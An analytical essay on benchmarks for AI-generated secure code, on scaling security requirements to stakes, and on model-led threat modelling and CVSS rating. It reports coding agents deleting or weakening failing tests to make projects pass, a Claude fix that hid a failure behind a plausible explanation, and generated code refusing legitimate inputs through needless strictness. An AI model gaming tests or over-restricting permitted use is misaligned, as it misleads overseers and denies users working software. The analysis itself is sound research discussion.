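*DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 307 short programming tasks written in ordinary language, each with functional tests and security tests. A security test specifies an attack and the result that the attack must not achieve. A language model judges whether the program resisted the attack, based on the code, its output and a record of which lines ran. The prompts don't describe where the program will run, so Patir and colleagues chose attacks that no application should allow. The benchmark therefore mostly measures baseline safeguards.

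*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests how models write the whole backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. The benchmark starts each program, runs functional tests and then attacks it with real exploits. A program that withstands these attacks may still have other flaws. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to write new exploits for the same scenarios. These matched or outdid the experts' originals, which suggests that the original security scores were somewhat too high.

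BaxBench publishes results for three prompts:

- No Security Reminder contains only the task.
- Generic Security Reminder also tells the model to follow security best practices.
- Oracle Security Reminder warns the model about the particular weaknesses that the exploits will test.

Vero and colleagues call the oracle prompt unrealistic because a developer could seldom predict all of these weaknesses. They use it to estimate the most that prompting alone could achieve. On 4 October 2026, the leaderboard showed these results for Claude Opus 4.5, averaged over the 14 frameworks. The last column is the second divided by the first.

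| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Security Reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| Generic Security Reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| Oracle Security Reminder | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

The generic reminder accounts for most of the improvement. Naming the exact weaknesses made the working programs even more secure, but fewer programs worked, so the share of programs that were both working and secure rose by only another 2.5 percentage points.

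### Results on short tasks

For the DualGauge test, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 did 59 Python tasks once with the requirements and once without.

| Tasks on which the code passed | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| All security tests | 44.1% | 78.0% |
| All functional tests | 42.4% | 33.9% |
| All tests of both kinds | 20.3% | 30.5% |

Giving the agent the requirements moved 23 tasks from failing to passing their security tests and three the other way, a gain too large to attribute to chance. In the log injection tests, the code passed none of nine without the requirements and all nine with them. The agent could evidently write this safeguard, so its earlier omissions look like specification failures. Newer models may still need the same help. According to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol passed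 a record 73% of Veracode's tasks in October 2026, but models in general had made little progress on log injection.

The DualGauge scores depend on the judge, which was GPT-4o in this test. A fault in the test system at first stopped 22 of the 59 programs written with requirements from starting. The judge still passed 44 of the 59 on every security test, so at least seven passed without running. After Farinha repaired the fault, 46 passed. The judge must have relied partly on reading the code. In 42 of these programs, the code included comments citing the security requirements. The judge gave such a comment as its reason in only two of 371 verdicts, but the comments could have influenced others.

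Absolute scores also vary between studies. Patir and colleagues ran Claude Code with the same model on all 307 tasks in Python, and 19.4% of its programs passed every security test. They used a different judge and a larger set of tasks, which may explain why Farinha's 44.1% is more than twice as high.

Before the run, he had chosen the joint measure, the number of tasks where the code both worked and was secure, as the main test. It rose from 12 to 18. Eight tasks improved and two got worse, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

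### Results on whole applications

For BaxBench, Farinha ran what he calls a direct-call test. For each scenario, an agent first consulted the selector and discarded the requirements that didn't apply, typically keeping 18 of 39. Claude Opus 4.5 then received the remaining requirements with the ordinary prompt and wrote the program in a single answer, using the FastAPI framework.

| Prompt for the 28 scenarios | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
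|---|---|---|---|
| No Security Reminder | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| The same prompt with selected requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Oracle Security Reminder | 27 | 23 | 85% |

The requirements raised the secure share to the level of the oracle prompt, although neither the selector nor the model had information about what the exploits would test. But the number of programs that were both working and secure rose by only one, because six programs gained that status and five lost it. At least five of the six that gained it had worked before but allowed an exploit, so the requirements fixed real flaws.

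Farinha didn't compare the selected requirements with the generic reminder. If that reminder makes 78% of working programs secure, as on the leaderboard, a group of 21 would contain 18 or more secure programs about 29% of the time. The result therefore can't show that a selected list of requirements works better than "follow security best practices". The DualGauge test also lacks this comparison, since only the group with requirements received any instruction about security.

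Claude Code with Opus 4.7 also wrote the 28 backends in two frameworks. The secure share of working programs rose from 70% to 83% in FastAPI and from 75% to 84% in Flask. The number of programs that both worked and were secure fell from 16 to 15 in FastAPI and from 18 to 16 in Flask. None of these samples is large enough to show whether the requirements change how many programs both work and are secure. With 28 scenarios, the direct-call test had only about a 14% chance of detecting an improvement of 12.5 percentage points.

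Larger joint gains in function and security seem possible. In Ilya Kabanov's study of tasks from real projects, a reminder to follow best practices raised the share of working, secure answers by only one to eight percentage points, according to Express Computer's *AI writes working code 90% of the time*. Having the model map out threats before coding raised that share from 24–36% to 43–49%. Xu and colleagues also tested their predicted weaknesses on BaxBench. Their method gave the best balance of function and security in all three programming languages tested, with a modest loss of function.

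### Refused secrets, passwords and fields

In the direct-call test, the requirements led to failures on six tasks that the model had passed without them. Two of these failures were ordinary errors. One program rejected every valid expression a user could enter, and the other needed a software package that wasn't installed. In the other four, the program rejected something the functional test sent.

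The easiest refusal to defend is the one where the program wouldn't start because the secret meant to protect its logins had only 11 characters. The standard that Farinha cites requires at least 256 bits, and 11 ordinary characters provide at most 88. The refusal also causes little trouble, because the developer sees the error before anyone uses the program and can fix it by replacing the secret once.

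Another program required passwords of at least eight characters, although the task set no minimum and the test registered a user with `pass1`. Eight characters is the minimum in the NIST guidelines that Farinha cites, and a public service has good reason to enforce it. There is less reason to enforce it for a family chore chart on a home network, where the users are children and an intruder could only give himself points.

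The third refusal is closer to a defect. The specification for a login request lists an email address and a password, and the program rejected the test's request because it also included the user's name. Rejecting extra fields can be useful when a program copies everything it receives into a user's record, since someone could add a field such as `"is_admin": true`. But this program needed only the two listed fields to log the user in, and could have ignored the name without becoming less secure. It also returned the error code for a failed login, so a user with the right password would have thought the password was wrong.

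The remaining program rejected a request without a content type, the label giving the data's format. Requiring this label can help stop another website from sending requests as a logged-in user. It helps much less in a service without logins, and it may block a simple script that omits the label.

A failed functional test therefore has to be interpreted. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a patch for the programming language PHP that stopped a crash by raising an error whenever the input looked unusual, but also blocked calls that PHP is supposed to handle. The patch was wrong because the project's maintainers had written a test specifically to check that PHP handles those calls. The password `pass1` in BaxBench looks more like a placeholder that the test's writer didn't expect anyone to reject.

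Farinha reran the tests on the programs Claude Code had written, with longer passwords and secrets and with card numbers that pass the usual check for typing errors. Among the programs written with security requirements, the number that were working and secure rose from 16 to 20 in FastAPI, compared with 17 without requirements. In Flask it rose from 17 to 19, the same as without them. He chose the new values after seeing which programs had failed, so the comparison favours his method, but it suggests that the original placeholder values caused several of the failures.

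They explain less on DualGauge. Of the 23 tasks that gained full security marks, 17 still failed a functional test. Farinha attributes seven of these failures to stricter code and four to details the task never stated, such as the exact form of the output. Four more probably or certainly came from the test system, and two were errors by the model. At least four of the 17 tasks had also failed a functional test without the requirements, so those failures aren't losses.

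### The same exchange at different stakes

Without the requirements, 17 of the 28 backends in the direct-call test were working and secure, nine worked but were exploitable, and two failed the functional tests. With them, the numbers were 18, three and seven. The number of exploitable programs fell by six, but only one more program was working and secure, and five more failed the functional tests.

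A bank would probably accept that exchange. Its developers would test the program before launch and fix whatever didn't work, but they could miss a vulnerability. The exchange is poor for an app that one person uses to store recipes, because hardly anyone would attack it and its owner may not know how to fix a program that won't start. In the expected-loss inequality, refusing legitimate requests adds to the cost *C*, and the low harm *H* means there is little benefit to offset it.

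The Fibonacci function is a small example of this. One DualGauge test requested the quadrillionth number. The version written without the security requirements ran until the test system stopped it after 60 seconds, while the version written with them rejected the request at once because it exceeded a limit. The benchmark passed both versions. The limit would be useful on a public server, where a few such requests could keep the machine too busy for anyone else. In a mathematician's notebook, it would only block numbers such as the 150,000th, which the computer could work out in seconds. The task called for handling endless loops, so some limit was reasonable, but the right one depends on who can call the function.

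### Extra controls that no test scored

Many of the additions did not affect the scores because each BaxBench scenario has only one to four security tests. Farinha searched the 28 programs written under each prompt for other security controls.

| Control | No Security Reminder | Oracle Security Reminder | With requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on requests or resources | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Public description of endpoints turned off | 0 | 0 | 21 |
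| Limits on the length of fields | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| Lockout after failed logins | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Claude Code and Codex omitted the first two, among other protections, when Ong and Vikati asked them to prepare applications for live use.

A text search shows only that the code for a control is present. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) reports a test in which three coding agents each built two applications. Every codebase contained code to limit requests, but none of the agents connected it to the application. Patir and colleagues examined a sample of security failures in detail and found that nine of ten programs that mishandled malicious input contained a check that looked sensible but missed the attack.

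A model told to limit requests also has to choose the number itself, which takes knowledge of the application. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) describes 28 applications that the security company Theori built with coding agents. Missing limits and similar weaknesses, which let an attacker exhaust the server's resources, made up 21% of the flaws. Theori's Andrew Wesie explains that a model would have to know how many requests the service should expect, and the code often doesn't contain that figure.

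A list of requirements can also have gaps. In one BaxBench scenario, an attacker could send a search pattern that would take the server an extremely long time to evaluate. The selector returned 41 requirements, but none covered this danger, and the program failed the test as it had without them. The model avoided the weakness when the oracle prompt named it.

Farinha proposes that benchmarks also measure conformance, the share of applicable requirements that a program meets. In the direct-call test, 27 of the 28 programs with requirements cited them in comments. He checked 202 citations of requirements that each correspond to a single control, and for 192 of them the control was in the same file. Such citations would make reviews easier, because a reviewer could go from each requirement to the relevant code. But a program could conform perfectly to a list that was far too strict for it, so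 conformance is a useful measure only if the requirements suit the program.

### One level for every task

Nobody has independently checked that choice. Farinha designed the manual, the selector and the experiment, judged the cause of each failure himself, and had no outside experts review the requirements. He also adjusted the instructions and settings during a day of trial runs that included 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks. But he finalized the requirements before he first used the benchmarks, and he published the programs and his records so that others can dispute his judgements. Each test used one model and one attempt per task, so another run could give noticeably different totals.

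He also used L2 throughout, because the benchmarks don't classify their tasks. The Fibonacci function and the login service therefore both got requirements for a medium-risk application, whatever their actual stakes. The experiment shows that a model can act on requirements it receives, but it did not test the part of the method that scales caution to the stakes. It also does not show whether L1 would have avoided the refused passwords and extra fields, or whether L3 would have added safeguards that worked.

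To test the levels, researchers could give a model the same backends at L1, L2 and L3, several times each, and compare the results with those from the generic reminder. Each backend would need a described setting, such as a chore chart for one family or a payment service for many shops. Reviewers would count needless safeguards as well as missing ones. Researchers should also give some backends the wrong level, such as L1 for the payment service. A model that noticed and questioned the mismatch would be using its own judgement of the stakes, which Farinha's method doesn't require.

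## What a risk assessment by the model would have to contain

In Farinha's experiment a person set the risk level. People who ask a chatbot for a small program seldom set one, and Ma and colleagues point out that a vague request hands the security decisions to the model. To make those decisions well, a model would have to work through roughly these steps:

1. Find what the code handles, such as money, personal records or control of a machine.
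2. Find who can reach it. This includes anyone whose text or files end up in the program, even if they never log in.
3. Estimate the harm of a failure and whether anyone could undo it. A backup restores a deleted task, but nobody can recall a leaked diagnosis.
4. Mark what is unknown, keeping what the user or the project has established apart from guesses.
5. Ask, or assume the higher of the plausible risk levels and say so.
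6. Choose safeguards. The baseline ones go in regardless, and the others depend on the answers so far.
7. Test the safeguards with attacks and with ordinary use, because a safeguard that locks out legitimate users has also failed.
8. Reassess when the use changes.

The first three steps assess the same things as the three scores in Farinha's manual. The fourth and fifth steps are for a model that has nobody to supply those scores.

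### Three requests

Suppose one user asks for "a to-do list that runs on my laptop, just for me". A programmer at a payment company asks for an endpoint that lets shop staff refund a payment. A third person writes only "write a function that finds a user by name".

| Step | To-do list | Refund endpoint | Find a user by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it handles | Task titles and notes | Money and payment records | Records about people, contents unknown |
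| Who can reach it | The owner | Staff of many shops, and anyone who steals a staff login | Unknown, and the name may come from a stranger |
| Harm, and can anyone undo it? | Lost tasks, which a backup restores | Stolen money, often gone for good once someone withdraws it | Trivial for a quiz league, grave for a women's refuge; a leak is permanent |
| What is unknown | Whether the notes hold anything private | Which staff may give refunds, and up to what amount | Nearly everything |
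| Ask or assume | No question; say that the app has no login | Ask both questions; until someone answers, allow only managers and small amounts | Assume an untrusted name and private records, and say so |
| Safeguards | Parameterised queries, no access from other computers, a backup | Parameterised queries, the ownership and amount checks, protection against repeats, an atomic transaction, an audit record | A parameterised query that returns only the columns needed |
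| Tests | Save "Buy Anna's present"; try to open the app from another computer | Refund another shop's sale, a negative amount and the same sale twice; then make an ordinary partial refund | Search for `' OR '1'='1`, for O'Brien and for a name that two people share |
| Reassess when | The owner wants to share the list | Customers can start refunds themselves | Someone connects the function to a web page |

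For the to-do list, the model can build its assumption into the program by making the app accept connections only from the computer it runs on. Someone who wants to open it to friends will usually have to change that setting first. This is more reliable than a comment saying the app has no login, which the next person may never read.

In the refund case, the model should search the project before asking any questions, since another file may already show who can give refunds. The questions in the table are for facts that the files don't contain.

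The third request gives the model almost nothing to assess, but it can still write this:

```python
def find_users(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

The name comes from outside the function and may be hostile, which is reason enough to use a placeholder even when the stakes are unknown. Selecting two columns instead of the whole row takes just as little effort, and keeps passwords and addresses out of the result if the table contains them. The function can't check whether the caller is allowed to see these people's records, because it has no information about who the caller is. The model should say so in a sentence, so that whoever connects the function to a web page adds the check there.

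Assuming the higher risk level doesn't mean adding everything a hospital would need. Let *q* be the probability that the software turns out to be high-stakes. By the same expected-loss reasoning as before, a safeguard that costs *C* is worth adding when:

*q* × (loss prevented at high stakes) + (1 − *q*) × (loss prevented at low stakes) > *C*

In the earlier invented example, the safeguard prevented an expected loss of 80 at low stakes and 80,000 at high stakes. If it costs 500, it is worth adding once *q* passes about 0.5% (one chance in 190). If it costs 20,000, *q* has to reach about 25%. A model that can't tell whether its code is for a quiz league or a refuge should therefore add the safeguard at once if it costs 500, but ask before building it if it costs 20,000.

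### Finding the threats

Security engineers often do the first two steps with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They start from a data-flow diagram, which shows how data moves between people, outside systems, processes and data stores. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) explains that each kind of element in the diagram has typical threats, such as information disclosure for a data store. In the refund endpoint, an employee of one shop refunding another shop's sale would be an elevation of privilege. The ownership check prevents this, and the audit record is there to counter repudiation.

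Language models can produce such lists. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which runs on GPT-5. They gave it diagrams and descriptions of two deliberately insecure applications built by other people. An expert then counted how many of the known flaws were covered by the threats it listed. They also gave the diagrams to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a fixed library.

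| Application and tool | Known flaws covered |
|---|---|
| AzureGoat, a cloud application: ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 |
| AzureGoat: Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank, a bank: ThreMoLIA with the diagram only | 46 of 63 |
| VulnBank: ThreMoLIA with some project documents | 54 of 63 |
| VulnBank: ThreMoLIA with more documents | 52 of 63 |
| VulnBank: the two runs with documents combined | 58 of 63 |
| VulnBank: Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 |

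Ten of VulnBank's flaws were in an AI customer-support feature, and Microsoft's tool missed all of them. Of the other 53, the combined ThreMoLIA result covered 48 and Microsoft's tool covered 35. Only the first batch of documents helped, although the two runs combined covered more than either alone.

The score doesn't penalize irrelevant threats. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, which is reasonable when a person will read the list and discard what doesn't apply. A coding model that built a safeguard for every threat would build many unnecessary ones. GPT-5's training data may also have included descriptions of these applications, though the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk. And the tool started from a diagram that people had drawn, which a one-line request doesn't include.

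Smaller tests are less encouraging. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well eight models, under 52 configurations, sorted threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but the researchers judged the gains too inconsistent and too small for reliable threat modelling.

### Rating the harm

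A risk assessment has to rank threats as well as list them. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. Its base metrics describe how attackers could exploit the flaw and what they could do to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its environmental metrics adapt the score to one organisation. For example, according to *From Description to Score* (2025), the organisation can multiply the effect on confidentiality by 1.5 if secrecy is very important to it and by 0.5 if it isn't.

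Suppose the function that finds a user pasted the name into its query, and a stranger could use this to read the whole table but not change it. In CVSS version 3.1, the score would be:

6.42 × (0.56 × *weight*) + 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*, rounded up to one decimal place

The 0.56 stands for a high loss of confidentiality. *AV* depends on how remotely an attacker can reach the flaw, *AC* on how difficult the attack is, *PR* on the access the attacker needs beforehand, and *UI* on whether a victim has to take some action. For an easy attack over the internet that needs no login and no action by a victim, *AC* is 0.77 and the other three are each 0.85.

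| Setting | Weight | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | 1 | 7.5 | High |
| Women's refuge | 1.5 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Quiz league | 0.5 | 5.7 | Medium |
| Quiz league, on one computer only (*AV* = 0.55) | 0.5 | 4.4 | Medium |

The code is the same in every row. Public databases such as the NVD rate only the base metrics, as *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) notes, so they would list this flaw as 7.5 for everyone. A model that learned severity from those databases has therefore learned ratings that don't take the setting into account.

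Models also have trouble with the base metrics. In *CoSA*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, to rate vulnerabilities from code. The models matched the official severity band in 15% to 35% of cases, depending on the model and the prompting method. Choosing at random among the four bands, from low to critical, would match it 25% of the time.

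The best prompted model, Qwen3 Coder, rated the attacker's route correctly in 63% of cases and the difficulty of the attack in 75%. It was less accurate on harm, the part of the assessment closest to stakes, scoring 36% for integrity, 32% for confidentiality and 23% for availability. Choosing at random among the three possible values would score 33%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to these models, because they were not trained on how the NVD assigns its ratings. UniXcoder, a much smaller model that Jiang and colleagues trained on such ratings, scored 83% on availability, probably because one value is very common and the model had learned to predict it. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of only about 84 vulnerabilities. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

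Adding evidence from the rest of the project raised the accuracy of the overall rating from 41% with UniXcoder to 47% with CoSA, the researchers' own system. One of their examples shows why the second step has to look beyond the function being written. A flaw in libsixel, an image package, lets a malformed GIF overwrite memory. The faulty function reads bytes and contains no sign of where they came from, so an assessor might conclude that an attacker needs access to the computer. But the image-loading function elsewhere in the package has an option to skip certificate checks, which suggests that it can fetch images from the internet. If so, an attacker could put the file on a website.

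Goldberg and Engelberg (2026), in *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*, measured how much the setting changes a severity rating in working systems. Cloud-security products scan an organisation's servers and storage and rate the severity of each problem they find. The study examined 599 of the rules behind these ratings and found that each one always gave the same severity, regardless of where the problem occurred. An AI agent then investigated 9,967 problems that two commercial products had rated high in eight organisations' live environments. It lowered 58.5% of the ratings, raised 16.6% and left the rest unchanged. For 62 of 138 rules, it raised some ratings and lowered others. For instance, a firewall that admits traffic from anywhere is a less serious problem if only an internal network lies behind it.

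About half of the decisions depended on a fact outside the flagged item, such as what was connected to it. Goldberg and Engelberg checked the deciding facts against the live systems and confirmed 99.4% of those they could test, or 82% if every unchecked fact is counted as wrong. This check doesn't establish that the new ratings were right. Both researchers also work for a security company and were testing their own system. Most of the recurring reasons concern whether an attacker could reach the item, so the study is good evidence that an agent can find out who can reach something but provides little evidence about whether it can judge the harm.

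Goldberg and Engelberg cite an encouraging result on the setting. The CVE-LLM system reads a manufacturer's descriptions of its products and fills in the environmental metrics for each new vulnerability. In use, with experts checking its output, it reached an F1 score of 0.98. But people asking for a function rarely provide such descriptions.

### Questions before coding

When the facts are missing, the model can prompt the user for them. A request to "fix the authentication bug" doesn't state what counts as fixed or what the threat model is. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, warns that a model will confidently fill in both.

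*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking questions about ordinary requirements helps a coding agent. Its 100 tasks came from real jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a second model, which knew all the requirements and played the client. A third model checked the client's replies. The agent then wrote the software without further help, and passed only if the software met every test.

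| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| The request and answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| All the requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Part of the gain comes from details such as the exact form of the output, which the tests require and the agent couldn't guess. The experiment also makes asking look easier than it is, because agents were told to ask about critical details and the simulated client knew every answer. *ClarEval* (2026), another test of clarifying questions, similarly tells the agent to ask when an instruction is ambiguous. Neither test shows how often an agent would ask without being told to, or measures questions about security.

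A model can also misunderstand the answer it gets. In 3% to 6% of cases where the client had fully explained a hidden requirement, the agents still described it wrongly. A model that has asked who may give refunds should therefore say how it understood the answer before it writes the permission check.

Being asked many questions tires users, especially those who chose an AI tool to avoid technical details. Some tests already count needless questions. *CONTRA* (2026) uses a benchmark with 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, allows at most five questions per task, and lowers a method's precision score when the method asks about a task that was already clear. A test of security questions could also count needless ones by including requests whose stakes are obvious, such as the to-do list for one laptop.

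Under the equation above, a question is worth asking only if the answer could change which safeguards the model writes and the project doesn't already contain it. For the function that finds a user, no answer would change the placeholder, so the model can write the code without asking. The model should also word its questions so that the user can answer them. Someone who can't program can't say how login sessions should expire, but can say whether strangers will sign up. *AM-Bench* (2026) records an agent that, before filtering some bank transactions, asked for the details missing from the task: which company to look for and where to write the result. It didn't ask who would be able to read the file, which would have taken one more line.

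### The same defaults everywhere, or caution that follows the stakes

If models rate harm this poorly, it may be better not to rely on their ratings. Koul and colleagues want lightweight internal prototypes to meet the company's full security standards. Morkonda and colleagues ask why secure code isn't an implicit requirement of everything a model writes. A default that ignores the stakes avoids the errors that arise when users misjudge or misstate them, or when a prototype goes live, as Moltbook did.

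The arithmetic supports this for cheap safeguards even when the user is honest. Suppose 2% of the apps that users call prototypes end up with high-stakes data. The safeguard from the earlier example then prevents an expected loss of about 1,680 (0.02 × 80,000 + 0.98 × 80), over three times its cost of 500. Users also notice an overly strict rule sooner than a missing permission check, which is another reason to include the safeguard.

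Those who want caution to follow the stakes can answer that the same 2% doesn't come close to justifying a safeguard that costs 20,000. That cost includes the loss of working features when strict code breaks them, as it did in several of Farinha's programs. Users who hit such a failure may remove the protection altogether. Strict rules can also interfere with each other. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of possible weaknesses named in a prompt, the share of safe code peaked at around three to five weaknesses. At 100, it had fallen below 40% for C++, and the model took about five times as long to write the code. Most of those 100 had little to do with the task, and the same would be true of most rules if a model received an organisation's entire rulebook for every function.

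Scaling caution to the stakes depends on a judgement that models make badly, and an underestimate is hard to notice. This is the best objection to scaling, and it is a reason to limit what the judgement controls. A model can decide about each safeguard separately instead of being strict or relaxed about the whole application. It should include baseline safeguards such as placeholders, scrambled passwords and ownership checks whatever the user says about the stakes. It can make storage private by default and require a deliberate step to make it public. Only burdensome measures, such as a second person's approval for large refunds, need evidence that the stakes are high.

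Ready-made parts would shrink that last group. Trail of Bits argues that models should assemble verified modules rather than write their own login systems. Koul and colleagues recommend templates that come with logins, private storage and checks on outside packages. If a tested component cuts the cost of an audit log from 20,000 to 500, the log becomes worth adding at a 0.5% chance of high stakes instead of 25%, leaving the two sides much less to disagree about.

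The model may still be given false context when it decides on measures that take more work. Claims that the stakes are low deserve more checking than claims that they are high, because a false claim of low stakes can remove a needed safeguard, while a false claim of high stakes wastes some work. Goldberg and Engelberg's agent verifies any claim about the environment, such as that a firewall protects a service, before relying on it. It also doesn't treat an empty search result as evidence of safety, because the data may never have been collected. A coding model could apply both rules. If the user describes an app as private but the project contains a sign-up page and a public web address, the model has a reason to ask about it. If the model finds no mention of medical data in the files it read, it shouldn't conclude that the app handles none.

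### Checks outside the model

Another objection is that none of this should depend on the model, because fixed checks are more reliable. Koul and colleagues point out that a rule in a prompt can stop working as soon as a user pushes back or rephrases the request. They distinguish guides, which steer the model before it acts, from sensors, which check its output and can be ordinary programs that return the same result every time. Their own team used both, loading a file of security rules at the start of every session and backing it up with automated checks.

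Tests written by the same agent that wrote the code provide no independent assurance. According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, agents sometimes get a failing project to pass by deleting or weakening the tests that fail, or by writing tests that expect the faulty behaviour. OWASP advises having people write the tests for logins, permissions, input checks and encryption by hand, and having the build system flag any test that an agent removes. Self-review also has limits. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with small open models, when a model diagnosed and repaired its own draft, the resulting code was safe only 54.9% of the time, far less often than when another model named the likely weaknesses first.

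At Trail of Bits, an outside check caught a persuasive mistake by Claude. Claude blamed a crash in Vendetect, the company's tool for finding copied code, on a function that calls itself, and submitted a detailed rewrite. The crash stopped, and the engineer reviewing the change found the explanation plausible. But the tool now produced no results, and its existing tests failed. The real cause was a project with two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the Mac's file system treated as the same file.

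Fixed checks are the better choice wherever someone can state the rule in advance. A program can reject code with a password written into it, however the model rated the stakes. It can't work out that refunds above a certain amount need a manager's approval, because someone has to decide that rule first. The assessment and the checks therefore depend on each other. A model could use its answers to the first five steps to propose a rule that one shop must never be able to refund another's sale. A person at the company would confirm the rule and write a test for it, and the build system would run the test on every later change, including changes by an agent that was never given the assessment.

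The last step most needs an outside check, because the model is usually not running when the use changes. The owner of the to-do list may put it online a year later without reopening the original conversation. The service that publishes it could ask at that point who will use the app and what they will store in it, and keep any app without a login private until the owner answers.
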